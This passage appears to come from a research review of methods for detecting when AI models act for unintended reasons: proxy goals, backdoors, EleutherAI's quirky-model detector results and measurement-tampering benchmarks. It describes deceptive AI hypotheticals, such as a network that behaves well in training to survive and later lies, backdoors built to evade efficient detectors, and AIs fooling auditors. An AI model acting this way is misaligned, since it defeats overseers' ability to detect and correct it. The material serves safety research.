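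Counting new features makes new mechanisms easy to see, but harmless mechanisms raise the count too. Mallen and colleagues used only easy questions as trusted data, because people can check the answers, and then tested their detector on hard ones. They note that this could make a threshold hard to choose, since the detector also has to classify honest answers to hard questions as normal. If those honest answers score almost as high as Bob's, the developer has to accept many false alarms or miss many real cases.

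### The proxy is active on every trusted example

If developers used the original CoinRun levels as the trusted set, running right would count as normal. Clustering wouldn't help either, because the agent would run right on every level. The clusters might differ in enemies or scenery, but the proxy would be equally active in all of them.

A detector might still flag a level where the coin is in a new place. If the agent's activations encode the coin's position, they will form a combination that never occurred in training, like the gull in the forest. But an agent that was really looking for the coin could trigger the same flag, so the flag would show only that the level is unusual, not what the agent is trying to do.

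Suppose the detector instead compared how much each feature *contributes* to the output, which is closer to the idea of a reason. In the bird classifier that uses only the background, shape contributes nothing on any photograph. For the gull in the forest, the background contributes just as it does for a typical landbird. The detector would raise no alarm even though the answer is wrong, and it would be working correctly, because the classifier's reason hasn't changed.

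ARC's procedure for leaving out rare reasons can't solve this problem either, because in CoinRun the bad reason accounts for all of the behavior in the trusted set.

### How a proxy gets into the trusted set

CoinRun is an extreme case of a general problem. Developers can usually check whether an output is correct but not why the model produced it. If they trust every example with a correct output, the trusted set will include any example where a proxy gave the right answer.

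Mallen and colleagues could rely on their trusted examples because they had trained the model to answer Alice's questions correctly and had kept Bob's questions out of them. A developer with an ordinary model doesn't have this information. If the model answered easy questions by checking for words such as "not", a developer checking its answers would find no error whenever that rule happened to work.

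Selecting correct outputs can even make the contamination worse. Suppose a classifier uses only the background, and 5% of the birds are on the wrong kind of background. It misclassifies exactly those birds. If the developer removes these errors, every bird left in the trusted set has a matching background. The removed photographs were the only evidence that a bird could appear on the wrong kind of background. Clustering within a class then has no rare group to find, and the detector treats using the background as normal.

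ARC's diamond example depends on a stricter check, that nobody tampered with the cameras. A comparable check for the bird classifier would require it to classify waterbirds on land correctly. That would rule out a classifier that relies only on the background, but a developer who thought of this check would already suspect the background.

### The proxy is a disposition that switches on later

A model may behave well in training only because doing so serves some other aim. ARC gives the example of a network that predicts videos but whose real goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. It predicts accurately during training because it has concluded that it must do so to survive. After deployment, it gives false answers to help start a robot rebellion.

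During training, the hidden aim affects every output in the same way, so clustering can't compare examples with the aim to examples without it, just as with CoinRun. If the network represents whether a rebellion could succeed, that feature may be "no" on every trusted example, in which case it doesn't vary either.

Unlike in CoinRun, this feature can change later, like the date check in Filan's day-50 example. A detector that tracks the feature could flag the change before the network finishes its first false answer, but it would not reveal the hidden aim during training.

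Only online detection could give this warning in time, because an offline detector needs a batch that already contains some of the false answers. Even an online alarm might not be enough. Christiano suggests shutting the system down and retraining it on the input that set off the alarm, but he adds that a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe in some situations, and that people may be unable to work out the right output.

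Backdoors are an imperfect test for this kind of detection. Jenner points out that a backdoored model has been trained to misbehave when the trigger appears, whereas a model with a hidden aim might misbehave without ever having done so in training. Some defenses would therefore work against backdoors but not against hidden aims. For example, further training on trusted data often weakens a backdoor, but for a model with a hidden aim, the trusted data is just the ordinary training data, on which the model already behaves well. Jenner suggests that inputs on which a spurious correlation breaks down, such as a picture of a waterbird on land, may be a better test.

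## Could two reasons differ and still be impossible to tell apart?

In principle, a model could produce the same output for two quite different reasons, with no practical way to tell which one applied. Christiano looked for such a case in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, and the closest he found was in number theory.

### A test that numbers pass for two reasons

The Fermat test checks whether a whole number $n$ is prime by choosing a smaller number $a$ at random and dividing $a^n$ by $n$. If the remainder is $a$, $n$ passes. Primes pass for every $a$. Most other numbers fail after a try or two, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every $a$.

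The smallest Carmichael number is 561 = 3 · 11 · 17. If a prime $p$ does not divide $a$, then $a^{p-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $p$, and so does $a$ raised to any multiple of $p-1$. For 3, 11 and 17, $p-1$ is 2, 10 and 16, all of which divide 560. So $a^{561}$ leaves the same remainder as $a$ when divided by each of the three primes, and therefore when divided by 561.

A prime passes because its only prime factor is itself, and $n-1$ obviously divides $n-1$. The number 561 passes because of three coincidences.

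Carmichael numbers are so rare that they hardly matter if you test numbers at random, but they matter more in a search. There is no prime between 558 and 562, but a search of that range using the Fermat test would return 561.

Christiano worries that an AI could choose its actions in a similar way. Suppose a model uses a single calculation to predict that cameras will show smiling people, whether the people are really happy or someone has tampered with the cameras. A search for actions with good predicted results could then end in tampering, even though nothing in the model distinguishes the two cases. Christiano calls this situation extremely weird, since the model would in some sense not know whether the people were there, but he still wants to rule it out because the result would be just as bad.

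### A discriminator can exist before anyone finds it

A stronger test, Miller–Rabin, does separate 561 from the primes. It uses the factorization 560 = 16 · 35. Dividing $2^{35}$ by 561 leaves a remainder of 263. Repeatedly squaring the remainder and reducing it modulo 561 gives 166 for $2^{70}$, 67 for $2^{140}$ and 1 for $2^{280}$.

If $n$ is prime and $x^2$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $n$, then $n$ divides $(x-1)(x+1)$, so it must divide one of the two factors. The remainder of $x$ is then either 1 or $n-1$. 67 is neither 1 nor 560, so 561 cannot be prime.

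The Fermat test may already have computed this evidence. Repeated squaring, a common way to compute $2^{561}$, passes through $2^{35}$, $2^{70}$, $2^{140}$ and $2^{280}$. A detector that read the remainders of these powers modulo 561 would find 67 followed by 1, but it would also need the rule that this never happens with a prime.

Christiano sees no obvious way to get from the Fermat test to a stronger one automatically. Mathematicians had no robust test until the 1970s. He would like a discriminator to be no harder to learn than the model it examines, which might be possible if a small edit to the model is enough to produce it.

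He put the chance at about 20% that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. In its favor, he knew of no clear counterexample. Primality testing isn't one, because good tests exist. But the claim would cover every possible circuit, and it is hard to look for counterexamples without a definition of "distinct mechanisms". If the claim is false, better interpretability tools would not help, because there would be no efficient discriminator to find. Developers would need other measures, such as making sensors harder to tamper with than the task is to do.

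With an ordinary proxy, a discriminator is more likely to be hard to find than not to exist. A developer who suspected that a Waterbirds classifier was using the background could easily train a detector for it, but one who didn't suspect this would be like a mathematician who knew the Fermat test but not Miller–Rabin.

### Does unlikely behavior always have an explanation?

ARC has since worked on a related question. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that whenever something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which map each string of $3n$ bits to a different string of $3n$ bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ such inputs, and in a random mapping each has about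 a $2^{-n}$ chance of giving such an output. The probability that none of them does is roughly

$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}$$

For $n = 10$, this is about 1 in $10^{445}$. Yet a circuit that flips every bit has the property, for an obvious reason. ARC conjectures that every circuit with the property has a fairly short explanation that a fast algorithm can check, and that the same algorithm would accept no explanation for 99% of random circuits.

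If the conjecture is false, ARC might stop believing that neural networks are explainable in the sense it needs. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) takes a first step toward a version for neural networks by working out which random networks behave enough like random functions for such a coincidence to be surprising. Dunbar and Aaronson think a false conjecture would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, including inside AI models. *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that the conjecture, together with a plausible extra assumption, implies stronger versions of itself.

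Neither follow-up settles the conjecture, and even a proof of it would not provide a detector. The conjecture is only that an explanation exists, which does not guarantee that anyone can find it. It also concerns a property of a whole circuit, whereas a detector has to identify which reason applied to one input.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of seeing two reasons where there is only one. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can each account for the same behavior in a language model. So even if a detector finds a different circuit on a new input, the model's reason may not have changed.

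### The data may not settle which feature is the intended one

Other limits come from the data, not from computational difficulty. In many tasks, the intended feature predicts the label equally well in every data source, while a spurious feature is more reliable in some sources than in others. Developers can use this difference to separate the two features if they know which source each example came from. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that when the sources have been mixed together, images and labels alone are not enough in general to separate them.

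The example uses handwritten digits in two colors. Half the data comes from each of two sources, and there are two possible accounts of how the data arose. The table shows how often each feature matches the label.

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape is the stable feature: shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Shape is the stable feature: color | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Color is the stable feature: shape | 80% | 70% | 75% |
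| Color is the stable feature: color | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The mixed data is identical in the two cases. Color and shape both match the label in 63.75% of examples, only color matches in 21.25%, only shape in 11.25%, and neither in 3.75%. A method that receives only this data has to give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

Lin and colleagues built both versions and tested them on images where the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. EIIL, which infers groups from a trained model's errors, scored 67.2% when shape was the stable feature but 17.8% when color was. Ordinary training scored 14.5% and 80.1%, respectively, and a method given the true sources scored 66.4% and 84.7%. So EIIL's good result in the first version depended on its reference model having learned the wrong feature.

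Activations don't remove this limit. They might show that a network uses color, but not whether its designers wanted it to. A person can usually judge that, so the theorem is less of an obstacle than it sounds when the proxy is recognizable.

Extra information about each example, such as when or where someone collected it, can also help. The method of Lin and colleagues requires that this information not help predict the label once the intended features are known. It also requires that, for every spurious feature, the information can be used to split the data so that the feature's relationship to the label changes. In a test on recognizing smiles in CelebA, where gender was the spurious feature, using seven other annotations, including "young" and "eyeglasses", raised the worst test accuracy from 47.6% to 67.3%, while using one made no difference.

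A proxy goal will often meet the second condition if its reliability varies, as it does for a source tag that appears only on some photographers' pictures. The proxy in CoinRun, running right, doesn't meet the condition because no split of the training levels would make it look less reliable.

### Backdoors and ordinary features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that backdoor detectors face the same problem, because without assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish an attacker's trigger from a natural feature. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet without changing the labels. Adding a hat to another picture then pushed the trained network toward "cat". The altered pictures are plausible photographs with correct labels, so it isn't clear that a detector should flag them. Some triggers also arise without an attacker.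 For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball".

Every backdoor detector must therefore assume something. Activation clustering and spectral signatures assume that poisoned examples are separable in the activations. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the data. If $g(k)$ is the average output on examples with a feature when the training set contains $k$ other examples with it, the feature's strength is

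$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

To estimate this, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and measured how much training on each image affected the output on every other image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly reinforced one another. Across eight attacks, the resulting scores distinguished poisoned images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.96. In one attack, removing the highest-scoring images and retraining raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 19.9% to 85.1%. Accuracy was 19.7% with activation clustering and 31.0% with spectral signatures, so the strong results from those two methods' original tests don't carry over to every attack.

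The assumption failed in one of the eight attacks, where 5% of the images were poisoned. Half the data already contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, and the measured strength was close to zero. Even when the researchers used their knowledge of which images were poisoned, the strength estimates identified them with an AUROC of only 0.609. Training on 30% of the data instead of half raised the AUROC to 0.993.

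A common proxy would probably have the same problem. In Waterbirds, 95% of backgrounds match the bird, so one more matching photograph should change very little. The intended feature may also be stronger than the proxy, and then the method would flag the wrong examples.

A trusted set without the trigger would also make it recognizable, but checking outputs alone can't keep a proxy out of the set.

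### A game of recognizing the trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a defender can recognize a trigger at the moment it appears. They define a game over a class of functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
2. Chance picks one input $x^*$ from the distribution as the trigger.
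3. The attacker chooses a second function $f^*$ from the class. It must differ from $f$ on $x^*$, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The defender can examine the function in full and has unlimited time. The best probability of winning that the defender can guarantee is then

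$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

Here $\Theta$ means up to a constant factor, and $d$ is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For neural networks, $d$ is roughly comparable to the number of parameters. The defender can win reliably only if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$, so a rare difference is easier to catch.

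The defender's winning strategy is to train several new functions on random examples labelled by the suspect function, and flag the input if most of them disagree with the suspect function on it. Each new function trains on so few examples that they probably include no input on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ, so it learns a function close to $f$. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, each would train on about 200,000 examples, and the proof implies that the defender would win at least about 98% of games.

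Proxy goals probably meet the rarity condition. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* points out that if the intended and actual behavior differed often in training, training would remove the difference. But the proof also assumes that the trigger is random, which isn't true of the inputs that expose a proxy. If a developer trained new agents to copy the CoinRun agent on its original levels, the new agents would probably learn to run right too. They would then agree with the original agent when the coin was moved, so the vote would not detect the proxy.

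Limited computing time makes the defender's position worse. Christiano and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for circuits in general no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even when the two functions differ on a single input. Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that an attacker can build a backdoored model that no efficient method can tell from a clean one without a triggered input. These results are discouraging for anyone hoping to find a proxy before an input exposes it.

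Both results concern deliberate attackers, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precisely hidden. ARC considers it plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in a looser sense, but developers can record the whole training process, which gives them information that the defender in the game lacks. In the theoretical construction, a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily detect the trigger.

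### Looking at the mechanism instead

For decision trees, a defender can win without training anything. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about the bits of an input until it reaches an answer. If the inputs are random bits, an answer that takes $q$ questions to reach applies to a fraction $2^{-q}$ of them. Suppose the original tree needs $q$ questions to answer the trigger and the altered tree needs $q^*$. The two trees disagree on every input that follows both paths, which is at least $2^{-(q+q^*)}$ of all inputs, so

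$$q + q^* \ge \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$$

If $\varepsilon$ is about one in a trillion, $q + q^*$ is about 40 or more. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, fewer than 0.1% of random inputs need 20 questions or more. The trigger is a random input for the original tree, so $q$ is almost certainly below 20, which makes $q^*$ greater than 20. Counting the questions is therefore enough for the defender to tell the difference.

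Christiano and colleagues think this kind of defense is more likely to work against a model that behaves well only in training, because the defense might detect the mechanism the model uses to infer whether it is in training. As far as anyone knows, the CoinRun agent has no such mechanism.

Counting questions works because a decision tree can't hide a rare path, but other kinds of model can. For a formula made of logic gates, a natural detector would check whether any gate receives an unusual pattern of inputs. Thomas Read found an altered formula that defeats this check because every gate receives only common patterns, even on the trigger. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the rare pattern again. A neural network might similarly hide a rare mechanism while keeping every activation within its normal range.

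## How well do activation detectors separate two known reasons in language models?

A detector can miss a mechanism even when nobody has tried to hide it. To test for this, researchers need a model that can give the same answer for two different reasons, and they need to know which reason applied each time. Mallen and colleagues' "quirky" models meet both requirements. They answer correctly for Alice and use a faulty rule for Bob.

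They wrote 12 sets of questions with two possible answers and trained eight language models on each set, which produced 96 quirky models. Bob's rules are plausible mistakes that often give the right answer:

| Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Is it east of Greenwich? |
| Do more than 30,000 people live in this city? | Is it in one of the ten most populous countries? |
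| Is this review positive or negative? | Does it contain any of 2,000 positive words? |
| Is this the right answer to the science question? | Does the answer appear in the accompanying passage? |
| Is this sum correct? | Is the result the true sum with its first digit raised by one? |

Tokyo is north of the equator and east of Greenwich, so the model should answer yes whether the prompt names Alice or Bob. Sydney is also east of Greenwich, so the model should incorrectly answer yes for Sydney when the prompt names Bob.

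When a model follows Bob's rule, its activations still contain information about the right answer. Mallen and colleagues trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on Alice's easy questions to recover the right answer. The best kind of probe had an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions.

### The name as a giveaway

Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector. They trained a probe at every layer on Alice's easy questions and recorded its output for each prompt. They then used the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far each new prompt's outputs were from those for the easy questions. The best versions of this detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. On most tasks where the model had clearly learned to answer differently for Bob, the AUROC was close to 1.

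However, every trusted prompt contained the word "Alice", and every anomalous prompt contained the word "Bob". A detector could have scored perfectly by flagging every prompt without "Alice", with no information about how the model reached its answer.

Johnston and colleagues made this harder by using sixteen Alice-like names and sixteen Bob-like names. They trained two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on all 32 names. The trusted set contained only questions from the easiest quarter, with four of the Alice-like names. The test used questions from the hardest quarter, with the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names. Every name in the test was new to the detector, so unfamiliarity no longer distinguished Bob-like names from Alice-like ones.

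With the extra names, the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral did the same or worse on every task except modular addition, and much worse on many. EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group behind these experiments, also reran the original probe-based detector and found a significant drop. This was surprising because a good probe for the answer should ignore the name. Some of the original 0.95 probably came from recognizing names, although the extra names may also have made Bob's rule harder for the models to learn.

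### What the detectors compared

Each detector takes a list of numbers from the model and applies a rule to score how unusual the list is. The simplest list is the activations at one layer.

Another input comes from *attribution patching*, which estimates how much each part of the model affects the answer. Let $S$ be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and let $a$ be the output of one attention head, a component that moves information between words. If a researcher replaced $a$ with its average value $\bar a$, the answer score would change by roughly

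$$\Delta S \approx (\bar a - a)^\top \frac{\partial S}{\partial a}$$

If a head's output were a single number, 3, with an average of 1 and a gradient of 0.5, the estimated change from replacing the output with its average would be (1 − 3) × 0.5 = −1. Actually replacing the outputs would take a separate run of the model for each head, whereas one backward pass gives all the estimates.

These estimates should reflect a model's reasons more closely than activations do, because replacing a feature that the model computes but never uses has no effect on the answer.

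For Llama, Johnston and colleagues also used features from sparse autoencoders they had trained on the original model, before it learned Bob's rules. A mechanism that appeared only during the later training might therefore not have had its own feature.

The scoring rules include the Mahalanobis distance and the *local outlier factor*. The local outlier factor compares how crowded the space is around a new example with how crowded it is around that example's neighbors:

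$$\mathrm{LOF}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N(x)} \frac{\rho(o)}{\rho(x)}$$

Here $N(x)$ contains the $k$ trusted examples nearest to $x$, and the density $\rho$ of a point is roughly one divided by its average distance to its nearest neighbors. Ordinary examples score about 1.

The two scores can conflict when the trusted examples form separate clumps. Suppose that activations for "yes" answers lie near 5 and activations for "no" answers lie near −5, with neighbors in each clump about 0.1 apart. A new example at 0 is at the trusted average, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero. But its nearest neighbors are about 5 away, so its local outlier factor is about 50.

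*Quantum entropy* is an offline score. It first rescales the activations so that the trusted examples have a variance of 1 in every direction. It then finds directions $v_j$ in which the batch has some other variance $\lambda_j$, and gives more weight to those with the most excess variance:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,(h \cdot v_j)^2}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = \exp\!\left(\alpha\,\frac{\lambda_j - 1}{\lambda_{\max} - 1}\right)$$

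Here $h$ is one input's activations after subtracting the trusted average and rescaling. If $\alpha$ is 0, every direction counts equally, so the score ranks inputs in the same order as the Mahalanobis distance. If $\alpha$ is 4, the direction with the most excess variance counts about 55 times as much as a direction where the batch varies no more than the trusted set.

### The same answer for a different reason

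Johnston and colleagues scored the detectors separately on questions where Alice's and Bob's rules give the same answer and on questions where they give different ones. When the rules agree, only the reason for the model's answer should differ between the two names. These are the average AUROCs over the tasks:

| Input and score | Mistral, agree | Mistral, disagree | Llama, agree | Llama, disagree |
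|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis | 0.828 | 0.790 | 0.750 | 0.712 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.841 | 0.807 | 0.763 | 0.768 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis | 0.831 | 0.811 | 0.682 | 0.609 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.844 | 0.840 | 0.747 | 0.718 |
| Autoencoder, count of new features | – | – | 0.747 | 0.715 |
| Activations, quantum entropy (offline) | 0.926 | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.766 |

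The detectors did about as well when the answers agreed as when they differed, so they did not depend on the model making a mistake. This is encouraging for early detection, because checking the model's answers could not have separated the two reasons when the answers agreed.

The small advantage on questions where the rules agree probably means little. It is an average over about ten tasks, and it reverses for quantum entropy on Mistral. In earlier results from EleutherAI, the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral scored 0.866 when the rules agreed and 0.856 when they didn't.

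### A reason or a name?

The comparison shows that the detectors don't need errors, but not that they respond to the rule the model is using. The model has to learn which names are Bob-like to apply Bob's rule in the right cases, so its activations presumably contain a feature for Bob-like names. A detector that picked up only that feature would do equally well whether or not the two rules agreed, as these detectors roughly did.

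On three tasks, Llama did not learn to answer hard questions differently for Bob, and the detectors did no better than chance. These tasks were the hemisphere questions, the science questions, and natural language inference (NLI), which asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The Bob-like names therefore weren't conspicuous in themselves. But a model that never learned to treat the names differently may not have sorted them into groups either.

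By contrast, the online detectors had an average AUROC of 0.878 for Mistral on modular addition, even though Mistral hardly learned Bob's rule for this task. The detectors must have relied on a difference between Alice and Bob prompts that had little effect on the answers.

EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations at a middle layer on the review task. Positive reviews separated from negative ones, and reviews where the two rules agreed separated partly from those where they disagreed. Prompts naming Alice did not separate from prompts naming Bob. This suggests that the model was computing something about both rules regardless of the name. A bird classifier can similarly compute both shape and background but use only one of them. If so, the activations at that layer give little indication of which rule will decide the answer.

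EleutherAI also looked for where the model switches between rules by replacing activations from an Alice prompt with those from an otherwise identical Bob prompt. On several tasks, a connection between the last two layers had a large effect. This fits the idea that the model computes both answers and selects one in its late layers. But the experiment needs known examples of Bob's behavior, so it can't serve as a detector.

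To separate the two explanations, researchers would need prompts that name Bob but on which the model uses the correct rule. The distinction matters for proxy goals. If something in the input makes a model switch to an unintended rule, detecting that trigger can be as useful as detecting the rule. But the CoinRun agent runs right on every level, so there is no switch to detect.

### Near-perfect on arithmetic, near chance elsewhere

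The averages also hide large differences between tasks. This table gives the average and best AUROC among the online detectors:

| Task | Average, Mistral | Average, Llama | Best, Mistral | Best, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
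| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| City population | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.952 | 0.583 |
| NLI | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.642 | 0.572 |
| Reviews | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 |

A developer can't count on achieving the best detector's score, because finding the best detector for a task requires examples already labelled as anomalous. On arithmetic, though, it wasn't necessary to pick the best detector. When Johnston and colleagues combined the Mahalanobis scores from all layers of Llama, AUROC was 1.000 on four of the arithmetic tasks and 0.964 on modular addition.

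On the other five tasks, the same detector scored between 0.365 and 0.541. Its overall average of 0.741 therefore combines about 0.99 on arithmetic with about 0.49 on these five, and it did not score near 0.741 on any task.

Some of these failures have ordinary explanations. Llama didn't learn Bob's rule on three of the tasks. The science questions were also severely imbalanced, with over 99% of the correct answers "true" in the easy set and over 99% "false" in the hard set, so Alice's hard questions looked unusual too. But the population questions had a similar imbalance, and the best detector on Mistral still reached 0.987 on them.

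Llama's results on the population questions and the reviews are the more worrying failures, because the model had learned to answer differently for Bob on both, yet the activation detectors were close to chance. EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop anomalous behavior that matters in practice without these methods reliably detecting it, and then made this line of work a lower priority. Llama was the more capable of the two models, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

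### How far apart the groups have to be

One measurement predicted success well. For each layer, the researchers took the squared distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob and divided it by the total variance of the activations:

$$s = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of all the test examples together, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the variances. No detector did well when $s$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The science questions were an exception.

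A rough calculation for the Mahalanobis detector gives a similar range. Both models have 4,096 activations at each layer. If these were independent and each had a variance of 1, the total variance would be 4,096. At $s = 0.01$, the squared distance between the averages would be about 41, so Bob's examples would score about 41 higher on average. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an ordinary example typically varies by about 90, so the scores would overlap heavily and AUROC would be about 0.62. At $s = 0.1$, Bob's examples would score about 410 higher and AUROC would be almost 1. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the close match may be partly luck.

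The calculation also shows that a gap can be easy to detect if its direction is known, but invisible to a detector that treats all directions alike. At $s = 0.01$, the two averages in this example are more than six standard deviations apart along the line that joins them. An online detector has no information about where that line is. Quantum entropy can use a batch to search for it, which may be why it did best. But Bob's examples were common in the test batch, and rare anomalies would add much less variance.

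Computing $s$ requires knowing which examples are Bob's, so a developer can't use it to predict whether a detector will work. EleutherAI looked for a substitute without this requirement, but the best candidate, the variance of the model's output scores, was only weakly related to $s$.

### More elaborate inputs did not help much

If detection depends on the distance between two groups of activations, different measures of that distance should succeed and fail on the same tasks. As expected, Johnston and colleagues found that, across tasks and layers, scores from the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those from the local outlier factor and 0.99 with the count of new autoencoder features.

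Attribution patching gave more independent results, with a correlation of 0.60. On Mistral's NLI questions, for example, the local outlier factor with all layers combined scored 0.957 using attribution and 0.513 using activations. Attribution sometimes did somewhat better than chance where activations did not, and the reverse was much less common.

EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that no attribution method consistently beat detectors that used only activations. Attribution did worse on average, and simply combining it with activations did not help. This is disappointing because attribution is supposed to measure what the model uses, not just what it represents.

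Two other methods tested for signs of falsehood or doubt. A probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from true statements scored 0.642 on Mistral. The other method, which rephrased each question to suggest an answer and measured how much the model's answer changed, scored 0.506. Bob's rules often give correct answers, so searching for falsehoods is a poor way to detect them.

### What an AUROC of 0.8 is worth

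An AUROC of 0.8 sounds respectable, but a detector at that level catches few anomalies once a developer limits the false alarms. Suppose that normal and anomalous cases both have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and that the two averages are a distance $d$ apart. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $z$. For an AUROC of 0.8, $d$ is about 1.19.

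If the developer accepts false alarms on 1% of normal cases, the threshold has to be 2.33 standard deviations above the normal average. This is still 1.14 standard deviations above the anomalous average, so the detector catches only about 13% of the anomalies.

Now suppose that one case in 1,000 is anomalous. Among 100,000 cases, the detector catches about 13 of the 100 anomalies and raises 999 false alarms. About 1.3% of its flags are correct. The table repeats the calculation for other values, keeping false alarms at 1%:

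| AUROC | Anomalies caught | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 13% | 1.3% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 8% |

At this false-alarm rate, only about 9% of a detector's flags would be correct, even if it caught every anomaly. Raising that share would require a much lower false-alarm rate.

The problem is worse for Llama. On arithmetic, the Mahalanobis detector would be near or beyond the bottom row of the table, but on the other tasks it would be near the top row, where it would do no better than flagging cases at random. A developer with no examples of Bob's behavior wouldn't know which situation applied.

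Johnston and colleagues suggest that such detectors may be useful for low-stakes tasks, such as picking out suspicious training examples to investigate or remove. At an AUROC of 0.8, discarding about 1% of the data would remove about 13% of the anomalous examples. For high-stakes uses, they conclude that both the detectors and the tests probably need to improve.

### Detecting tampered measurements

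The researchers who built the quirky models planted the unintended rule themselves. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test that doesn't require this, a practical version of ARC's problem of the diamond and the cameras. A language model reads a description of events and predicts several measurements. The detector has to distinguish *real positives*, where all the measurements are positive because the desired outcome happened, from *fake positives*, where they are all positive even though it didn't. Its trusted set contains only examples in which the measurements match the truth.

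The simplest of the four datasets contains short computer programs that start with a diamond in a vault. A "protector" and a "robber" then change the contents. Three measurements check the vault's maximum shine, its maximum hardness, and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond, but a rock of the same hardness remains, and the protector has rewritten the code for the other two checks so that they always pass. The trusted programs use 29 kinds of simple action that never lead to tampering, while the untrusted programs also use 76 harder kinds.

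The second dataset consists of stories GPT-4 wrote about an AI that must reach a profit target. The AI may plan to earn the money or to fool the auditor, and the measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what the auditor would find. The third dataset involves editing a text according to a list of conditions, so the text can have certain features without meeting the condition of interest.

The fourth contains programs that may pass all their tests without being correct. For example, if a program is supposed to add two numbers and the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2, a program that doubles the first number will pass both.

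The technique that worked best on most of the datasets, *probing for evidence of tampering*, uses examples in which the measurements contradict each other:

1. Train a language model to predict the measurements.
2. Collect the untrusted examples in which some measurements are positive and others negative. In the diamond programs, this is strong evidence that somebody interfered.
3. Train a probe on the model's activations to distinguish these examples from the trusted ones.
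4. Apply the probe to examples in which every measurement is positive, in the hope that successful tampering looks similar to tampering that partly failed.

Another technique, *dirtiness probing*, is closer to ordinary offline anomaly detection. It trains a probe to distinguish trusted examples with all-positive measurements from untrusted ones. This should work if fake positives look less like the trusted set than real positives do.

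On the diamond programs, four techniques beat the simple alternatives of training a model only on the trusted examples or only to predict the measurements. Roger and colleagues describe this result inconsistently, in one place as almost matching a probe trained on the true labels and in another as not close to it. On the stories, probing for evidence of tampering did best but was far from perfect, while a probe trained on the true labels was almost perfect. The information was therefore in the activations, but the techniques could not fully extract it without labels. Some of the simple alternatives did worse than chance on the stories, ranking fake positives above real ones.

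Probing for evidence of tampering also helped on the edited texts, but fell well short of what training on the true labels achieved. On the programs with tests, no technique beat the simple alternatives. Even a probe trained on the true labels did poorly there, and the model had trouble predicting the test results. A program that passes some tests and fails others also usually just contains a mistake, so contradictory results are not evidence of tampering. A companion post, *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, describes the technique as useful but not robust.

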